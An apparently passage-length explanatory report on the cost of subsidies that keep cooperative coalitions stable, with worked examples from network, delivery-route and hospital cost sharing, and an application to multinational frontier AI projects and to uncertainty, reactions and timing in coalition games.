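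If connecting two customers directly never costs more than connecting them through other points, at least half of a Steiner tree's cost is recoverable. A walk around the Steiner tree reaches every customer and uses each link twice, so a spanning tree of direct connections costs at most twice as much. The sponsor can therefore charge each customer half of their stable charge for the spanning tree. No coalition then pays more than its own Steiner tree would cost, and the charges cover at least half of the bill. In tests, Skorin-Kapov's method recovered far more than half. According to Bachrach and colleagues, it isn't known whether the recoverable share for Steiner trees always equals the inverse of the integrality gap, as it does for set cover.

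### Sharing a delivery route

The farmers who share a delivery vehicle divide the cost of the shortest round trip that starts at their client, visits every farm and returns. Finding such a trip is the traveling salesman problem. Besson Niebles and colleagues describe a general way to put an upper limit on the subsidy, using a second game that has a nonempty core and in which no coalition has a higher bill than in the original. Charges in the second game's core are also stable in the original game, so the sponsor needs to pay at most the difference between the grand coalition's bills in the two games.

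The spanning tree can serve as the second game. Removing one leg from a round trip leaves a tree, so the cheapest tree never costs more than the trip. Driving around that tree uses each link twice, so the trip costs at most twice as much as the tree. The farmers can therefore cover at least half the bill. Besson Niebles and colleagues state this result for all traveling salesman games, but their proof, like the bounds below, requires every road to cost the same in both directions.

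A better limit comes from a fractional trip, which can include a fraction of a leg, such as half. A real trip must enter and leave every group of stops, so in a fractional trip the fractions on the legs between any group and the remaining stops must add up to at least 2. Toriello and Uhan used fractional trips in 2013 to show that the subsidy is at most a third of the bill, because a real trip costs at most 1.5 times as much as the best fractional one.

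Any tighter bound on the integrality gap lowers this limit. Most researchers expect the true maximum gap to be 4/3, which would limit the subsidy to a quarter of the bill. Jin, Klein and Williamson (2026), in *Maximum Entropy is a 10/7-Approximation Algorithm for the TSP*, give the best general bound as 1.5 − 10⁻³⁶, which is too close to 1.5 to make a practical difference to a sponsor. There has been more progress on networks where every link has the same length. Gupta, Sohrabi and Tuncel (2026), in *Approximating graphic TSP by b-matchings*, prove that the gap for these networks is at most 89/64, the first improvement on 7/5 in 14 years.

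| Distances | Largest possible gap | Subsidy, as a share of the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Any, if the same both ways | Just under 3/2 | At most 33.3% |
| Number of equal links between stops | At most 89/64 | At most 28.1% |
| Any, if the 4/3 conjecture is true | 4/3 | At most 25% |

The farmers may not need a subsidy even when the gap is above 1. Suppose six places form two triangles with sides of length 2, and roads of length 1 connect matching corners. The shortest round trip is 10. A fractional trip that uses half of every side and all three connecting roads is only 9, so the bound allows a subsidy of 1. But if one of the places is the client, the other five are farms, and Kuipers proved in 1993 that five or fewer farms never need a subsidy. The core can be empty with six farms, or with four if roads can cost more in one direction than in the other.

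For larger associations, Besson Niebles and colleagues suggest satisfying only two kinds of coalition: each farmer alone, and each group of everyone but one. These match the two complaints that the farmers had about their association. If the farmers can't satisfy all of these coalitions without help, the smallest subsidy that does so is

c(N) − (sum of the n bills that leave out one farmer) / (n − 1).

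The formula comes from the same counting used for the hospitals, where it gives the full $1.5 million. For 20 farmers, it requires 21 route calculations, while checking every coalition would require more than a million. Groups it doesn't check may demand more, so the full subsidy must be at least as large as the formula's result.

The paper also gives two quick upper limits on this partial subsidy: the largest amount that any one farmer adds to the joint bill, and the average cost of the n − 1 cheapest trips to a single farm. For six farmers whose separate trips would cost 20, 30, 30, 40, 50 and 60, the second limit is 34. Neither limit applies to the full subsidy.

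The association and the local government used these results as a basis for discussion. Their actual deliveries involve several clients, fixed time windows and a vehicle with limited capacity, so the cost of a coalition's route is harder to calculate than in the model.

### Gaps in actual instances

Integrality gaps can be tiny in practice, as in the experiments in *Cooperative Integer Programming Games*, where players pool their budgets to choose from 50 indivisible items with random weights and profits. These players share a profit instead of a cost, but the same method limits the subsidy. A 1975 result of Owen's implies that the core would never be empty if the players could buy fractions of items. Payments that are stable in this fractional game are also stable in the original game, so the subsidy is at most the difference between the grand coalition's values in the two games.

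The table shows four of the instances in which coalitions could pool their resources fully, which makes the game superadditive.

| Players | Value with whole items | Upper limit with fractions | Subsidy needed, at most | Subsidy allowed by √n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3,105 | 3,114.0 | 0.29% | 100% |
| 8 | 5,609 | 5,614.7 | 0.10% | 183% |
| 16 | 10,341 | 10,344.9 | 0.04% | 300% |
| 30 | 20,876 | 20,876.5 | Under 0.01% | 448% |

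The gaps are small because the players share a single budget, so the best fractional plan needs to divide at most one item, and no item earns more than 100. As more players join, the divided item becomes a smaller part of the total.

The core was empty in the eight-player instance. Instead of adding a subsidy, the authors let the players split into coalitions that are stable on their own, which reduced the total from 5,609 to 5,606. In the other seven fully pooled instances that they solved to optimality, requiring stability did not reduce the total. They warn that losses this small aren't typical of all such games. For example, if three players earn nothing alone, 10 as any pair and 12 together, splitting up loses 17% of the total, and keeping all three together takes a subsidy of 25% of the total.

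The experiments used only one random instance for each combination of player number and pooling rule, and each instance had many small items. The hospitals' bill is for a single large machine, and their subsidy is 17% of that bill.

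## What the bounds imply for a joint AI project

Training a frontier AI model, one at or near the limit of current capability, is more like buying the hospitals' single large machine than filling a budget with small items. Running a model costs more as the number of users grows, so each country can pay for its own use, but training it costs the same for one country as for ten. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) bases its case for joint projects on this difference. Countries that share the training cost can afford a better model than any of them could alone. They may still disagree about how to divide the gains, and some may be able to leave and build a model without the rest.

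### Current proposals

On December 2, 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission. The partners are pooling public computing capacity and private investment to create a laboratory, according to the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026) reports private commitments of €800 million over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of over €1 billion, with work expected to start in the second quarter of 2027.

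Three published plans go further. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) has the most detailed terms, including a draft treaty, although Forethought calls it work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong. AGI here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. The plan is modeled on Intelsat, an organization that governments set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. Abecassis and colleagues propose a partnership without the United States or China. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) takes its name and some of its rules from CERN, the European particle physics laboratory.

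| Plan | Members | Funding | Terms for leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Nine founders: US, UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Others can buy in. | Founders invest in proportion to their equity: 52% for the US and 15% for the other eight together | No withdrawal clause. Countries that train frontier models without permission lose AI-related trade. |
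| Abecassis and colleagues | "Bridge powers", which have AI talent and computing power but too little to stay at the frontier alone | Shared funding, plus contributions of computing power, data or staff | None |
| Petropoulos and colleagues | EU and EEA countries, the UK, Switzerland and Canada | €30–35 billion over three years from the EU, governments and companies | Expulsion for serious breaches. CERN's seven-year funding commitment is a model. |

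None of the three plans calculates a payment that would keep members from leaving. Their budgets cover the cost of building the system, but a group could raise all of that money and still have an empty core. A seven-year funding commitment doesn't solve this, because a member could keep paying its dues while building a rival system with others.

### What counts as the project's value

The natural choice for v(N) is what the finished system earns its members, minus the cost of building it and what they would have had without the project. The project's stability depends on what the members want from it.

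Suppose the states only want access to a good model. Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading computing cluster will cost $10.8 billion in 2027. Five states that share this equally pay $2.16 billion each. If four of them leave and build the same cluster, they pay $2.7 billion each, and members of a smaller group pay even more. When every group must pay the same fixed cost, no group gains by leaving, so the project needs no subsidy. That changes if a smaller group would be content with a cheaper model, just as two hospitals were content with the standard machine. Abecassis and colleagues point to DeepSeek and Mistral, which came fairly close to frontier performance while spending less.

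If the members want profits or a strategic lead, a group that can build the system alone takes the whole prize and shares it among fewer members. Forethought's project fits this case because it aims for at least a temporary monopoly on AGI and pays out profits in proportion to investment. A simple game is a reasonable first model for it. A project that offers its members guaranteed access should therefore need a smaller subsidy to stay together than one that offers shares in a monopoly.

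Forethought's main reason for wanting a single project is that a developer without close rivals could be free to slow down at dangerous moments. This benefit doesn't belong in v(N), because people everywhere would enjoy it whether or not their country is a member, and the members can't divide it among themselves. It gives a sponsor a reason to subsidize the project to keep it together, and its value limits how much the sponsor should be willing to spend.

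### What a breakaway group could build

Computing power is the easiest resource to use for weights. Abecassis and colleagues give totals for October 2025, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip: 1,079,000 for the United States, 231,000 for China and 79,000 for the other G7 countries. Total capacity has grown since then, but only the shares and the quota matter in a weighted voting game. With these three players, the result depends on the quota as follows:

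- Above 310,000, China and the other G7 countries can't build the system together. The United States has a veto, and the subsidy is zero.
- From just above 79,000 up to 310,000, the United States can build it alone, and so can China, with help from the other G7 countries if necessary. Stable payments total 2, so the subsidy equals the prize.
- At 79,000 or below, all three can build it alone, and the subsidy is twice the prize.

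These totals are for countries, but companies own most of the chips. Suppose that four American companies held equal shares of the US total and decided independently, and that the quota was just over half of all the computing power. Counting China, there would be five players, any three of which could reach the quota, while no two could. The ratio would be 5/3 and the subsidy 67% of the prize. If the US government controlled all four companies' chips, the subsidy would be zero. Anyone who applies the model therefore has to decide first whether the players are states or companies.

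The US share also raises a problem for Forethought's plan. If the United States can build AGI alone, a 52% stake will keep it in the project only if the project is worth at least 1.92 times (1/0.52) what it could earn alone. Forethought lists several reasons why joining might benefit the United States, such as shared costs, foreign talent and a secure supply of chips, as well as threats that would make going alone less attractive, including an embargo on chipmaking equipment. Together, these benefits and threats would have to make the joint project worth nearly twice as much as going alone.

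The quota is much harder to estimate than the weights. Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading training run will cost $2.8 billion in 2027 and $6.6 billion in 2028, but they also cite a forecast of clusters costing hundreds of billions of dollars by 2028. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. EFAI's €800 million over five years is far below the lowest of these figures, although the laboratory will also have public computing capacity.

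A breakaway group needs chips, researchers and trained models as well as money. As with the pipeline, port and refinery in the flow games, the subsidy depends only on the stage that is cheapest to stabilize, so one indispensable supplier is enough to bring it down to zero. This is one way to explain why Forethought includes the Netherlands and other countries essential to making advanced chips among the founders. But Petropoulos and colleagues put the average life of an AI chip at four years, so a group that leaves with its chips could keep using them for a while after losing its supplier.

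### Five developers

Five developers, A to E, hold 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1 units of computing power. Any group whose units reach the quota can build the system alone, and the system is worth 1. The table shows the stable payments with the smallest total.

| Quota | Groups that could leave and build | A | B and C, each | D and E, each | Subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 80% |
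| 6 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 50% |
| 7 | 5 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

With a **quota of 5**, the sponsor pays 1/5 for each unit, for a total of 9/5, or 1.8. No smaller total is stable, because this is the game that reached that ceiling for five players.

With a quota of 6, the sponsor pays 1/6 for each unit, or 1.5 in total. The groups ABD, ACE and BCDE each have exactly 6 units, so each must receive at least 1. Each developer belongs to two of these groups, so twice the total pay must be at least 3, and the total must be at least 1.5.

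With a quota of 7, A is the only veto player, because the other four developers have only 6 units between them. The only stable division gives A the whole prize and needs no outside money.

The three cases have the same developers and computing power but differ in which groups could succeed without the rest. At a quota of 6, nine of the ten groups that could leave include A. The tenth, BCDE, is the only reason the project needs a subsidy. At a quota of 7, five groups could still leave and build the system, but all five include A, so the sponsor can satisfy every group by paying A.

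With no subsidy, the four developers who hold two-thirds of the computing power get nothing. They are unlikely to join on those terms, which none of the three plans proposes. Forethought's project shares profits in proportion to investment. If the five developers were paid in proportion to their computing power, keeping the coalition stable at a quota of 7 would take a total payment of 9/7, a subsidy of 29%. At quotas of 5 and 6, proportional pay is the cheapest option.

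A better training method could also lower the quota after the developers have signed. At a quota of 4, A and D could build one system while B and C built another. If both systems were worth the full prize, stable payments would be 1/4 per unit, or 2.25 in total, and the subsidy would rise from 80% to 125%. A sponsor who budgets for today's quota may therefore run short.

### Who could pay

A sponsor who knows nothing about the members' resources can still use the exact ceilings for projects with few members, as long as no two separate groups could both build the system. The subsidy is then at most 50% of v(N) for three members, 67% for four and 80% for five. For seven members, the number of states in EFAI, the ceiling is 133%, and for Forethought's nine founders the square-root bound gives 200%. If computing power alone decides who can build the system, the subsidy stays below 100% for any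 number of members.

These are large sums. If five members build a system worth €30 billion more than it costs, the ceiling on the subsidy is €24 billion. For comparison, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU's €30 billion call for giant AI data centers had only about €1 billion in committed money in July 2026. If the five members' system were worth $1 trillion more than it costs, the ceiling would be $800 billion.

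A government that wants several of its own companies to work together is the most plausible sponsor. It is outside the group, it can tax the rest of the economy, and it would benefit from a safer project. For a group of states, a sponsor is harder to find. The European Commission can contribute to a European laboratory, but most of the EU's budget comes from its member states, which means much of that money would come from inside the group. The United States and China are outside the partnership that Abecassis and colleagues propose, but the partnership is meant to make its members less dependent on those two countries. Both therefore have more reason to pay members to leave than to stay.

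If every major state is a member, no outsider is large enough to pay the subsidy. A philanthropic foundation could not cover a large share of it. Windfall clauses, in which AI companies promise to give away part of any extreme profits, might eventually raise enough, but only after the AI system has made those profits, and the companies might well be members themselves. A tax on members would work only if states that left still had to pay it, and no authority could collect such a tax from a major power.

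Forethought would set aside 10% of the project's equity for countries that agree not to train frontier models, with half divided equally and half by population. China, with about a sixth of the world's population, would get roughly 1%. It would also get access to some of the project's models, the right to trade in AI products and a promise that members won't use AI to violate its sovereignty. If China could earn much more by building its own system, the equity would do little to stop it.

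### Limiting what a breakaway group could do

The alternative is to make leaving less profitable. The ceilings show how far a restriction has to go. If no breakaway group can earn more than two-thirds of v(N), a project with three members needs no subsidy. The limit is 60% for four members and 56% for five. For the five developers at a quota of 5, the subsidy is

1.8c − 1,

where c is the fraction of v(N) that a breakaway group could earn. The subsidy is 80% when c is 1, 44% when c is 0.8 and 8% when c is 0.6. Each percentage point off the value of leaving saves 1.8 points of subsidy. Forethought's threat to cut uncooperative countries off from AI trade would work in this way, but it would have to cost the five developers' breakaway groups 44% of v(N) to replace the subsidy completely.

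A project can also lower c by staying well ahead. Forethought wants the project to fund training runs three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt, which would leave a breakaway system far behind. Forethought acknowledges that this has the drawback of speeding up AI development.

Sharing control of the hardware may be cheaper. Forethought proposes spreading the project's data centers across the founding countries and giving every founder a kill switch, so that no group could seize the centers and carry on alone. Suppose the five developers move a fifth of their computing power into these shared centers. B, C, D and E then have 4.8 units left outside them, which is less than the quota of 5, so A has a veto. The subsidy falls from 80% to zero, but A can claim the whole prize. If the developers move two-fifths instead, even the four largest have only 4.8 units outside the shared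 centers, so no group can build the system without the others. Every way of dividing the prize is then stable, including an equal one, but any member can shut the project down.

The rules for the trained model involve the same trade-off. Forethought proposes encrypting the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and giving each founder a part. Two-thirds of the founders would have to agree to unlock them, so any six of the nine could take the model. If that were all a breakaway group needed, the ratio would be 9/6 and the subsidy 50%. Requiring eight founders would cut the subsidy to 12.5%. Requiring all nine would remove it, but any one founder could then keep the others from using the model.

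A treaty could restrict AI development everywhere instead of pooling it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) drafts such a treaty. Its executive council would begin with the United States and China, make new decisions only by consensus, and approve inspections. If the limits held, no breakaway group could reach the quota, so no subsidy would be needed to keep the coalition together. But the members would have no joint system to share, and the treaty would depend entirely on verification. There is some political support for such oversight. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reports that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body.

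Subsidies have some advantages over restrictions. A sponsor needs no power over the members and only has to check that they have stayed. Members also don't have to hand over chips or accept a kill switch before joining, which matters because a state that fears being trapped may refuse to sign. The main argument against subsidies, apart from their size, is that they reward the ability to leave. At a quota of 5, each unit of computing power earns its owner a fifth of the prize. If E buys one more unit, AB and CDE can both build the system, and the required subsidy rises from 80% to 100%. Members who expect to be paid for staying therefore have a reason to build up the capacity that makes the project unstable.

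For companies under one government, a subsidy is feasible, and the government can also restrict what they do outside the project. A project among major states has to rely mainly on restrictions, because hardly anyone outside it is left to pay a subsidy. Some plans combine joint development with restrictions. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), for example, pairs a US-led partnership of allies with a non-proliferation treaty for AI. Restrictions might also make up for a limited subsidy. Under the formula for the five developers, if a sponsor can afford only 20% of v(N), restrictions have to keep any breakaway group from earning more than two-thirds of v(N).

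## Conditions under which the bounds misstate the price

All the bounds so far, including those applied to the joint AI project, assume that a group that leaves can earn a fixed, known sum of money, regardless of when it leaves or what the other members do. But what a group can earn may depend on how the others react, and members may want things that money can't buy. The sponsor may not know how much a group could earn, and the amount may change after the sponsor has paid.

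### When the others react

A country that quits a fishing agreement catches more if the remaining members keep limiting their own catch than if the agreement collapses. Game theorists model such cases as partition function games, in which a coalition's value depends on which coalitions the other players form.

Suppose three players earn 100 together and 60 as any pair. A player who leaves alone earns 40 if the other two stay together and 10 if they split up. If every player expects the other two to stay together, each must receive at least 40, so the players need 120 in total and the subsidy is 20. If every player expects them to split up, no subsidy is needed, because dividing the 100 equally gives each player 33.3, which is more than 10, and each pair 66.7, which is more than 60.

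Only one player at a time can earn 40 by leaving. If all three leave, they earn 30 in total, so the sponsor's 20 protects a gain of 70. The total under the first expectation, 3 × 40 = 120, wrongly makes it look as if the players could earn that much by splitting up and the subsidy only made up for a wasteful merger.

The square-root bound can fail for the same reason. Suppose ten members earn 100 together. If one leaves, that member earns 50 and the other nine earn 50 between them. Any further split leaves everyone with nothing. Merging never lowers the total, yet each member must receive 50 to stay, so the ratio is 5, which exceeds the bound of √10, or about 3.2.

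*Partition function form games with probabilistic beliefs* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) reviews the main assumptions about how the remaining players respond. For the three players, these assumptions give the following results.

| The remaining players are expected to | A lone leaver expects | Subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| Do whatever hurts the leaver most | 10 | 0 |
| Split up completely | 10 | 0 |
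| Stay together | 40 | 20 |
| Do what is best for themselves | 40 | 20 |

The last row follows because the other two earn 60 together and only 20 apart. A subsidy of zero is enough only if each player believes that the other two would split up if that player left, even though splitting up would cost them 40. Unless the players have bound themselves to dissolve the partnership when anyone leaves, a sponsor should budget for 20.

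A player may also be unsure whether the other two will stay together after it leaves. If it thinks they will with probability p, leaving is worth 10 + 30p. The subsidy is zero until p reaches 7/9, or about 78%, and 90p − 70 above that, so it is 11 when p is 90%. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos prove that the core can be non-empty when players are interchangeable. In the three-player game, the condition is that a lone leaver's p is low enough. In larger games, it is that leavers give less weight to the outsiders forming a few large groups as the number of players grows. Their reason for the second condition is that many outsiders are hard to coordinate. That reason is weak when the outsiders already belong to a working organization.

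In these examples, a leaver gains when the others stay together. In other games the leaver loses, for instance when the others form a stronger competitor. In such games, three interchangeable players who earn the most together never need a subsidy to keep one of them from leaving alone, because a lone leaver earns the most when all three are alone, and that is at most a third of v(N). *Optimistic and pessimistic approaches for cooperative games* (2024) gives a test for such games. If a division of v(N) gives no coalition more than its most optimistic value, it also gives every coalition at least its most pessimistic value, so leavers who expect the worst need no subsidy to stay.

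Other players' reactions to a departure can affect stability even when no money changes hands. In an example from *Coalitional stability under myopic expectations and externalities* (2025), player 1 works with 2, and 3 works with 4. Players 1 and 3 would leave to work together if 2 and 4 then paired up. The stability of the original pairing therefore depends on whether 1 and 3 take that response into account.

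### When money can't buy what members want

A member may want control, security or status, which a sponsor can't always provide or move from one member to another. Each coalition then has a set of possible outcomes for its members, rather than a single total to compare with v(N). Bachrach and colleagues leave these nontransferable utility games and partition function games to future research, and expect that subsidies for them may take more complicated forms.

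*Linear Production Games with Non-transferable Utilities* (Martínez Mori and Toriello, 2025) gives the example of a transit agency with three riders who each pay a $1 fare. Line A is long and serves all three. Line B is short and serves only riders 2 and 3, who live and work downtown. Suppose, for illustration, that each dollar pays for one trip a day on line A or two on line B, and that each rider wants as many trips as possible.

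If the agency spends all $3 on line A, each rider gets three trips. Riders 2 and 3 could instead take their $2, run line B themselves and get four each. The agency can keep them by spending $2 on A and $1 on B. This plan is stable and needs no subsidy, but it gives riders 2 and 3 their four trips by cutting rider 1 from three to two.

A sponsor who wants rider 1 to keep all three trips has to give each of the other two riders one more trip. Adding service on line B to do this costs $0.50, while adding it on line A costs $1 and also gives rider 1 a fourth trip. The required subsidy depends on which outcome the sponsor wants and how the sponsor spends the money.

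The Bondareva–Shapley theorem has only a partial counterpart here. Martínez Mori and Toriello describe a condition, which Scarf published in 1967, that guarantees a non-empty core. It requires that, for any set of balanced weights, the grand coalition can provide every list of benefits that each coalition with positive weight could secure for its own members. A game can fail this condition and still have a non-empty core, and the condition doesn't measure how much is missing.

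Sometimes the sponsor can count the subsidy in units of the good itself. Wu, Xu and Biró (2026), in *Capacity Modification for Matching with Couples*, study the assignment of doctors to hospitals, where couples look for two jobs together. An assignment is stable if no doctor or couple could get jobs they prefer from hospitals that would take them. In one example, a couple and three single doctors want jobs at two hospitals with two places each. Both hospitals rank one partner first and the other last.

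No assignment is stable. If the couple has jobs, at least one single doctor has none, and the hospital that employs the lower-ranked partner would prefer that single doctor. If the couple has no jobs, the single doctors fill only three places, so the lower-ranked partner can take the free place while the other partner displaces a single doctor. Adding one place at the second hospital makes a stable assignment possible and gives all five doctors their first choice.

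Wu and colleagues prove that, if couples accept either two jobs or none, a sponsor can always make a stable assignment possible by changing each hospital's capacity by at most two places and raising the total by at most one. Unlike the square-root bound, this limit on the total increase doesn't grow with the number of participants. In 12,830 generated or reconstructed markets with no stable assignment, adding at most one place per hospital always made one possible, and a single extra place was enough in 96.4% of the markets. The sponsor may still have to move places between hospitals, which could be harder than paying for a new place.

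Committee seats are a form of control that voters can't trade for money. Becker, Greger and Peters (2026), in *Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections*, consider voters who each approve some of the candidates and want as many of them elected as possible. A group can claim seats in proportion to its size. With 100 voters and ten seats, 30 voters who could all do better by choosing three candidates of their own would have a justified complaint. The paper proves that there is always a committee that avoids every such complaint, so no voters need compensation.

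The proof uses payments only as bookkeeping. Each voter has a budget of 1 to divide among the winners he or she approves, and keeps back a reserve at least as large as any one of those payments. No winner collects more than q, the number of voters per seat, and the supporters of any loser hold less than q in reserve. Suppose a group prefers another set of candidates. Its members pay the winners in that set what they paid before, and pay each new candidate they approve their full reserve. Each member approves more candidates in the new set than in the committee, so each pays at least 1. But the new set collects less than q per candidate, so the group is too small to claim that many seats.

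Before this result, researchers used two kinds of factor to measure how close a voting rule came to stability. Under a group-size factor of 2, the 30 voters would have to number 60 before their complaint counted. Under a utility factor, the group stays the same size, but its members must gain more before they can object. These factors can replace a subsidy when members bargain over seats, but neither converts into a budget.

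### When the sponsor doesn't know the values

Members who know more than the sponsor about their alternatives have a reason to exaggerate them. The three firms that earn 20 alone, 80 in a pair and 100 together, for example, need a subsidy of 20. If firms 1 and 2 claim they could earn 90 as a pair and the sponsor believes them, the cheapest stable payments change from 40 each to 45, 45 and 35. The two firms gain 10 between them, 5 from the sponsor and 5 from firm 3.

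False claims can also lower what the group produces. In an example from *Coalitional Games with Stochastic Characteristic Functions and Private Types* (2019), players 1 and 3 together have an expected value of 9/16, while players 2 and 3 have 3/16. Player 2 would normally receive nothing, but can exaggerate its ability, take player 1's task and be paid for it.

If the group always stays together, a player's expected pay can't depend on how well that player claims he or she would do without an agreement. Van Damme and Lang (2022), in *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information*, consider players who know that agreement is better for all of them but don't know how well the others would do without it. When every negotiation ends in agreement, nobody has to fall back on the alternative, so if pay did depend on the reported alternative, each player would report whichever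 one brought the highest pay. With more than two players, the argument requires that one player's alternative reveal nothing about another's.

The same reasoning applies to pairs that report together. Suppose each pair of firms is equally likely to be able to earn 60 or 80, independently of the other pairs, and only its members know which.

| Pairs that could earn 80 | Probability | Subsidy if the sponsor knows the values |
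|---|---|---|
| None | 1/8 | 0 |
| One | 3/8 | 0 |
| Two | 3/8 | 10 |
| Three | 1/8 | 20 |

A sponsor who knew the values would pay 6.25 on average. A sponsor who doesn't know them must let each pair expect at least 80 to keep the firms together in every case, so the average subsidy is 20. This sponsor can save money only by letting the group break up in some cases. Van Damme and Lang point out that people who see an agreement fail when a better outcome is available have a reason to renegotiate, which weakens the threat of a breakup.

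The subsidy can be smaller if the firms sign up before they know their alternatives. Each pair then expects to earn 70 by leaving, so the firms must receive 105 in total and the subsidy is 5. This works only if they can't leave once they learn the true values. *The fiscal limits of efficient trade* (2026) studies the same change in timing for trade and for dividing jointly owned assets. If people decide whether to take part before learning what the goods are worth to them, the organizer may no longer need to run a deficit.

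Even when nobody is hiding anything, the sponsor may have data on only some coalitions. *Learning Cooperative Games* (Balcan, Procaccia and Zick, 2015) solves the linear program using only the coalitions in a random sample. The resulting payments never cost more than full stability would, and they probably satisfy most other coalitions drawn in the same way. A general formula for sample sizes in *A Learning Framework for Distribution-Based Game-Theoretic Solution Concepts* (Jha and Zick, 2019) implies that the sample for this problem needs to grow only roughly in proportion to the number of players, although the number of coalitions doubles with each new player.

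Payments that satisfy most coalitions may not keep the grand coalition together. With ten players, payments that satisfy 99% of the 1,023 coalitions could still leave ten coalitions with a reason to break away. The method is more useful if it samples the coalitions that tend to form in practice, such as pairs of firms that have worked together before.

According to *Learning the Expected Core of Strictly Convex Stochastic Cooperative Games* (2024), no method can use a finite number of noisy observations to find payments that are stable on average in every game. For the three firms, only payments of 40 each are stable at a total of 120, so slightly underestimating a pair's value leaves some pair with less than it could earn alone. The paper gives a method for strictly convex games, in which players add more value the larger the group they join. In other games, the sponsor can add a margin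 to the estimates. If the estimate of 80 for each pair could be 4 too low, planning for 84 raises the three firms' subsidy from 20 to 26.

Even with good data, a sponsor may have to set the payments before anyone knows the coalition values. A robust core contains only divisions that are stable in every possible case. For the firms whose pairs could earn 60 or 80, such a division again requires a subsidy of 20. With a subsidy of 10, the sponsor can give two of the pairs 80 each and the third 60, which is stable half the time. With no subsidy, only one pair can receive 80, and the division is stable a quarter of the time.

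Sakr, Araldo and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Investment under Revenue Uncertainty Based on Stochastic Coalitional Game Theory*, argue that stability in every case is too strict a standard for investments, which always carry some risk. They calculate a minimum probability of stability for a network operator and several service providers who jointly pay for computing equipment. In their simulations, this minimum reached 100% when the providers were of similar size. When revenues varied widely, it was too low to be informative. The investment was still likely to be profitable for everyone, but a member who makes a profit may still leave to earn more.

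The project's own earnings can be uncertain too. *Cooperative games with uncertainty* (Grabisch and Lorenzini, 2026) describes a two-step approach by Charnes and Granot in which members first receive promises and later adjust them to the actual result, for instance by cutting everyone's pay in proportion. Suppose the sponsor adds a fixed 20 and promises the three firms 40 each, but the project earns 85 instead of 100, so each firm gets 35. If a pair could still earn 80 elsewhere, it would do better by leaving than by staying for 70. To keep the three firms together, the sponsor would have had to guarantee the total of 120.

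Members act on what they believe, even if the sponsor's estimate is better. *Distributionally robust stability of payoff allocations in stochastic coalitional games* (2023) lets each coalition form beliefs from its own data. If every pair of firms wrongly believed it could earn 90, the sponsor would have to pay 35 instead of 20, or convince the firms that they were mistaken.

### When promises and alternatives change

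Members may take the money and leave if the sponsor pays in advance, and the sponsor may be tempted not to pay if payment comes afterwards. If the three firms see only an 80% chance that the sponsor will pay, it has to promise them 25 to match a certain payment of 20. Placing the money with a third party who releases it only if nobody leaves would remove both problems.

The sponsor must also be willing to withhold the money. Suppose each pair of firms expects that, if it left, the sponsor would offer it 10 more than its outside earnings to come back. Leaving is then worth 90 to each pair instead of 80, and the required subsidy rises from 20 to 35. A sponsor who badly wants to keep the group intact may therefore pay more than one who would let it break up.

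Bachrach and colleagues describe work by Monderer and Tennenholtz on sponsors who promise payments that depend on what each player does. If the players believe the promise, the sponsor can sometimes get the desired outcome without paying anything. In the earlier example with a lone leaver, the sponsor could promise the other two players slightly more than 40 between them if they split up after a departure. They would then do better apart, and a leaver could expect only 10, so nobody would leave and the sponsor would owe nothing. But players may doubt that a sponsor who wants cooperation would pay the remaining two to separate.

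A coalition's alternatives can also improve while a project is under way. *On the Core of Dynamic Cooperative Games* (2012) describes a stricter form of stability, the strong sequential core, for games with several stages. Any coalition may leave at any stage but cannot return, so payments must be high enough at every stage, not just in total.

Suppose the three firms earn 100 together in each of two years, while a pair could earn 60 in the first year and 80 in the second. A pair that leaves at the start earns 140, so the three firms must receive 210 to stay together, and the subsidy seems to be 10. But if the sponsor pays 10 at the start and the firms share each year's money as it comes in, they have only 100 to divide in the second year. At least one pair then receives less than 80 and leaves.

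The same 10 is enough if the firms put 10 of their first-year earnings into a fund and take the other 90. In the second year, the sponsor adds 10 to the fund, and the firms that have stayed share 120. If the firms won't leave money in a fund, the sponsor has to pay 20 in the second year.

If alternatives get worse instead, so that a pair could earn 80 outside in the first year and 60 in the second, the sponsor can pay the 10 at the start. With equal shares, each pair then receives 73.3 in the first year, which is less than it could earn outside, and 66.7 in the second, which is more. The firms will accept this only if they trust that the project will last. If they don't, the sponsor has to pay 20 in the first year.

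When alternatives stay the same from year to year, the sponsor must pay the subsidy every year. If each pair could earn 80 a year, a single payment of 20 would remove the reason to leave for only one year, so the sponsor would have to pay 20 annually. At an interest rate of 5%, an endowment that paid 20 a year indefinitely would cost 400. Applying a stability ratio to one year's earnings therefore gives the subsidy for that year only.
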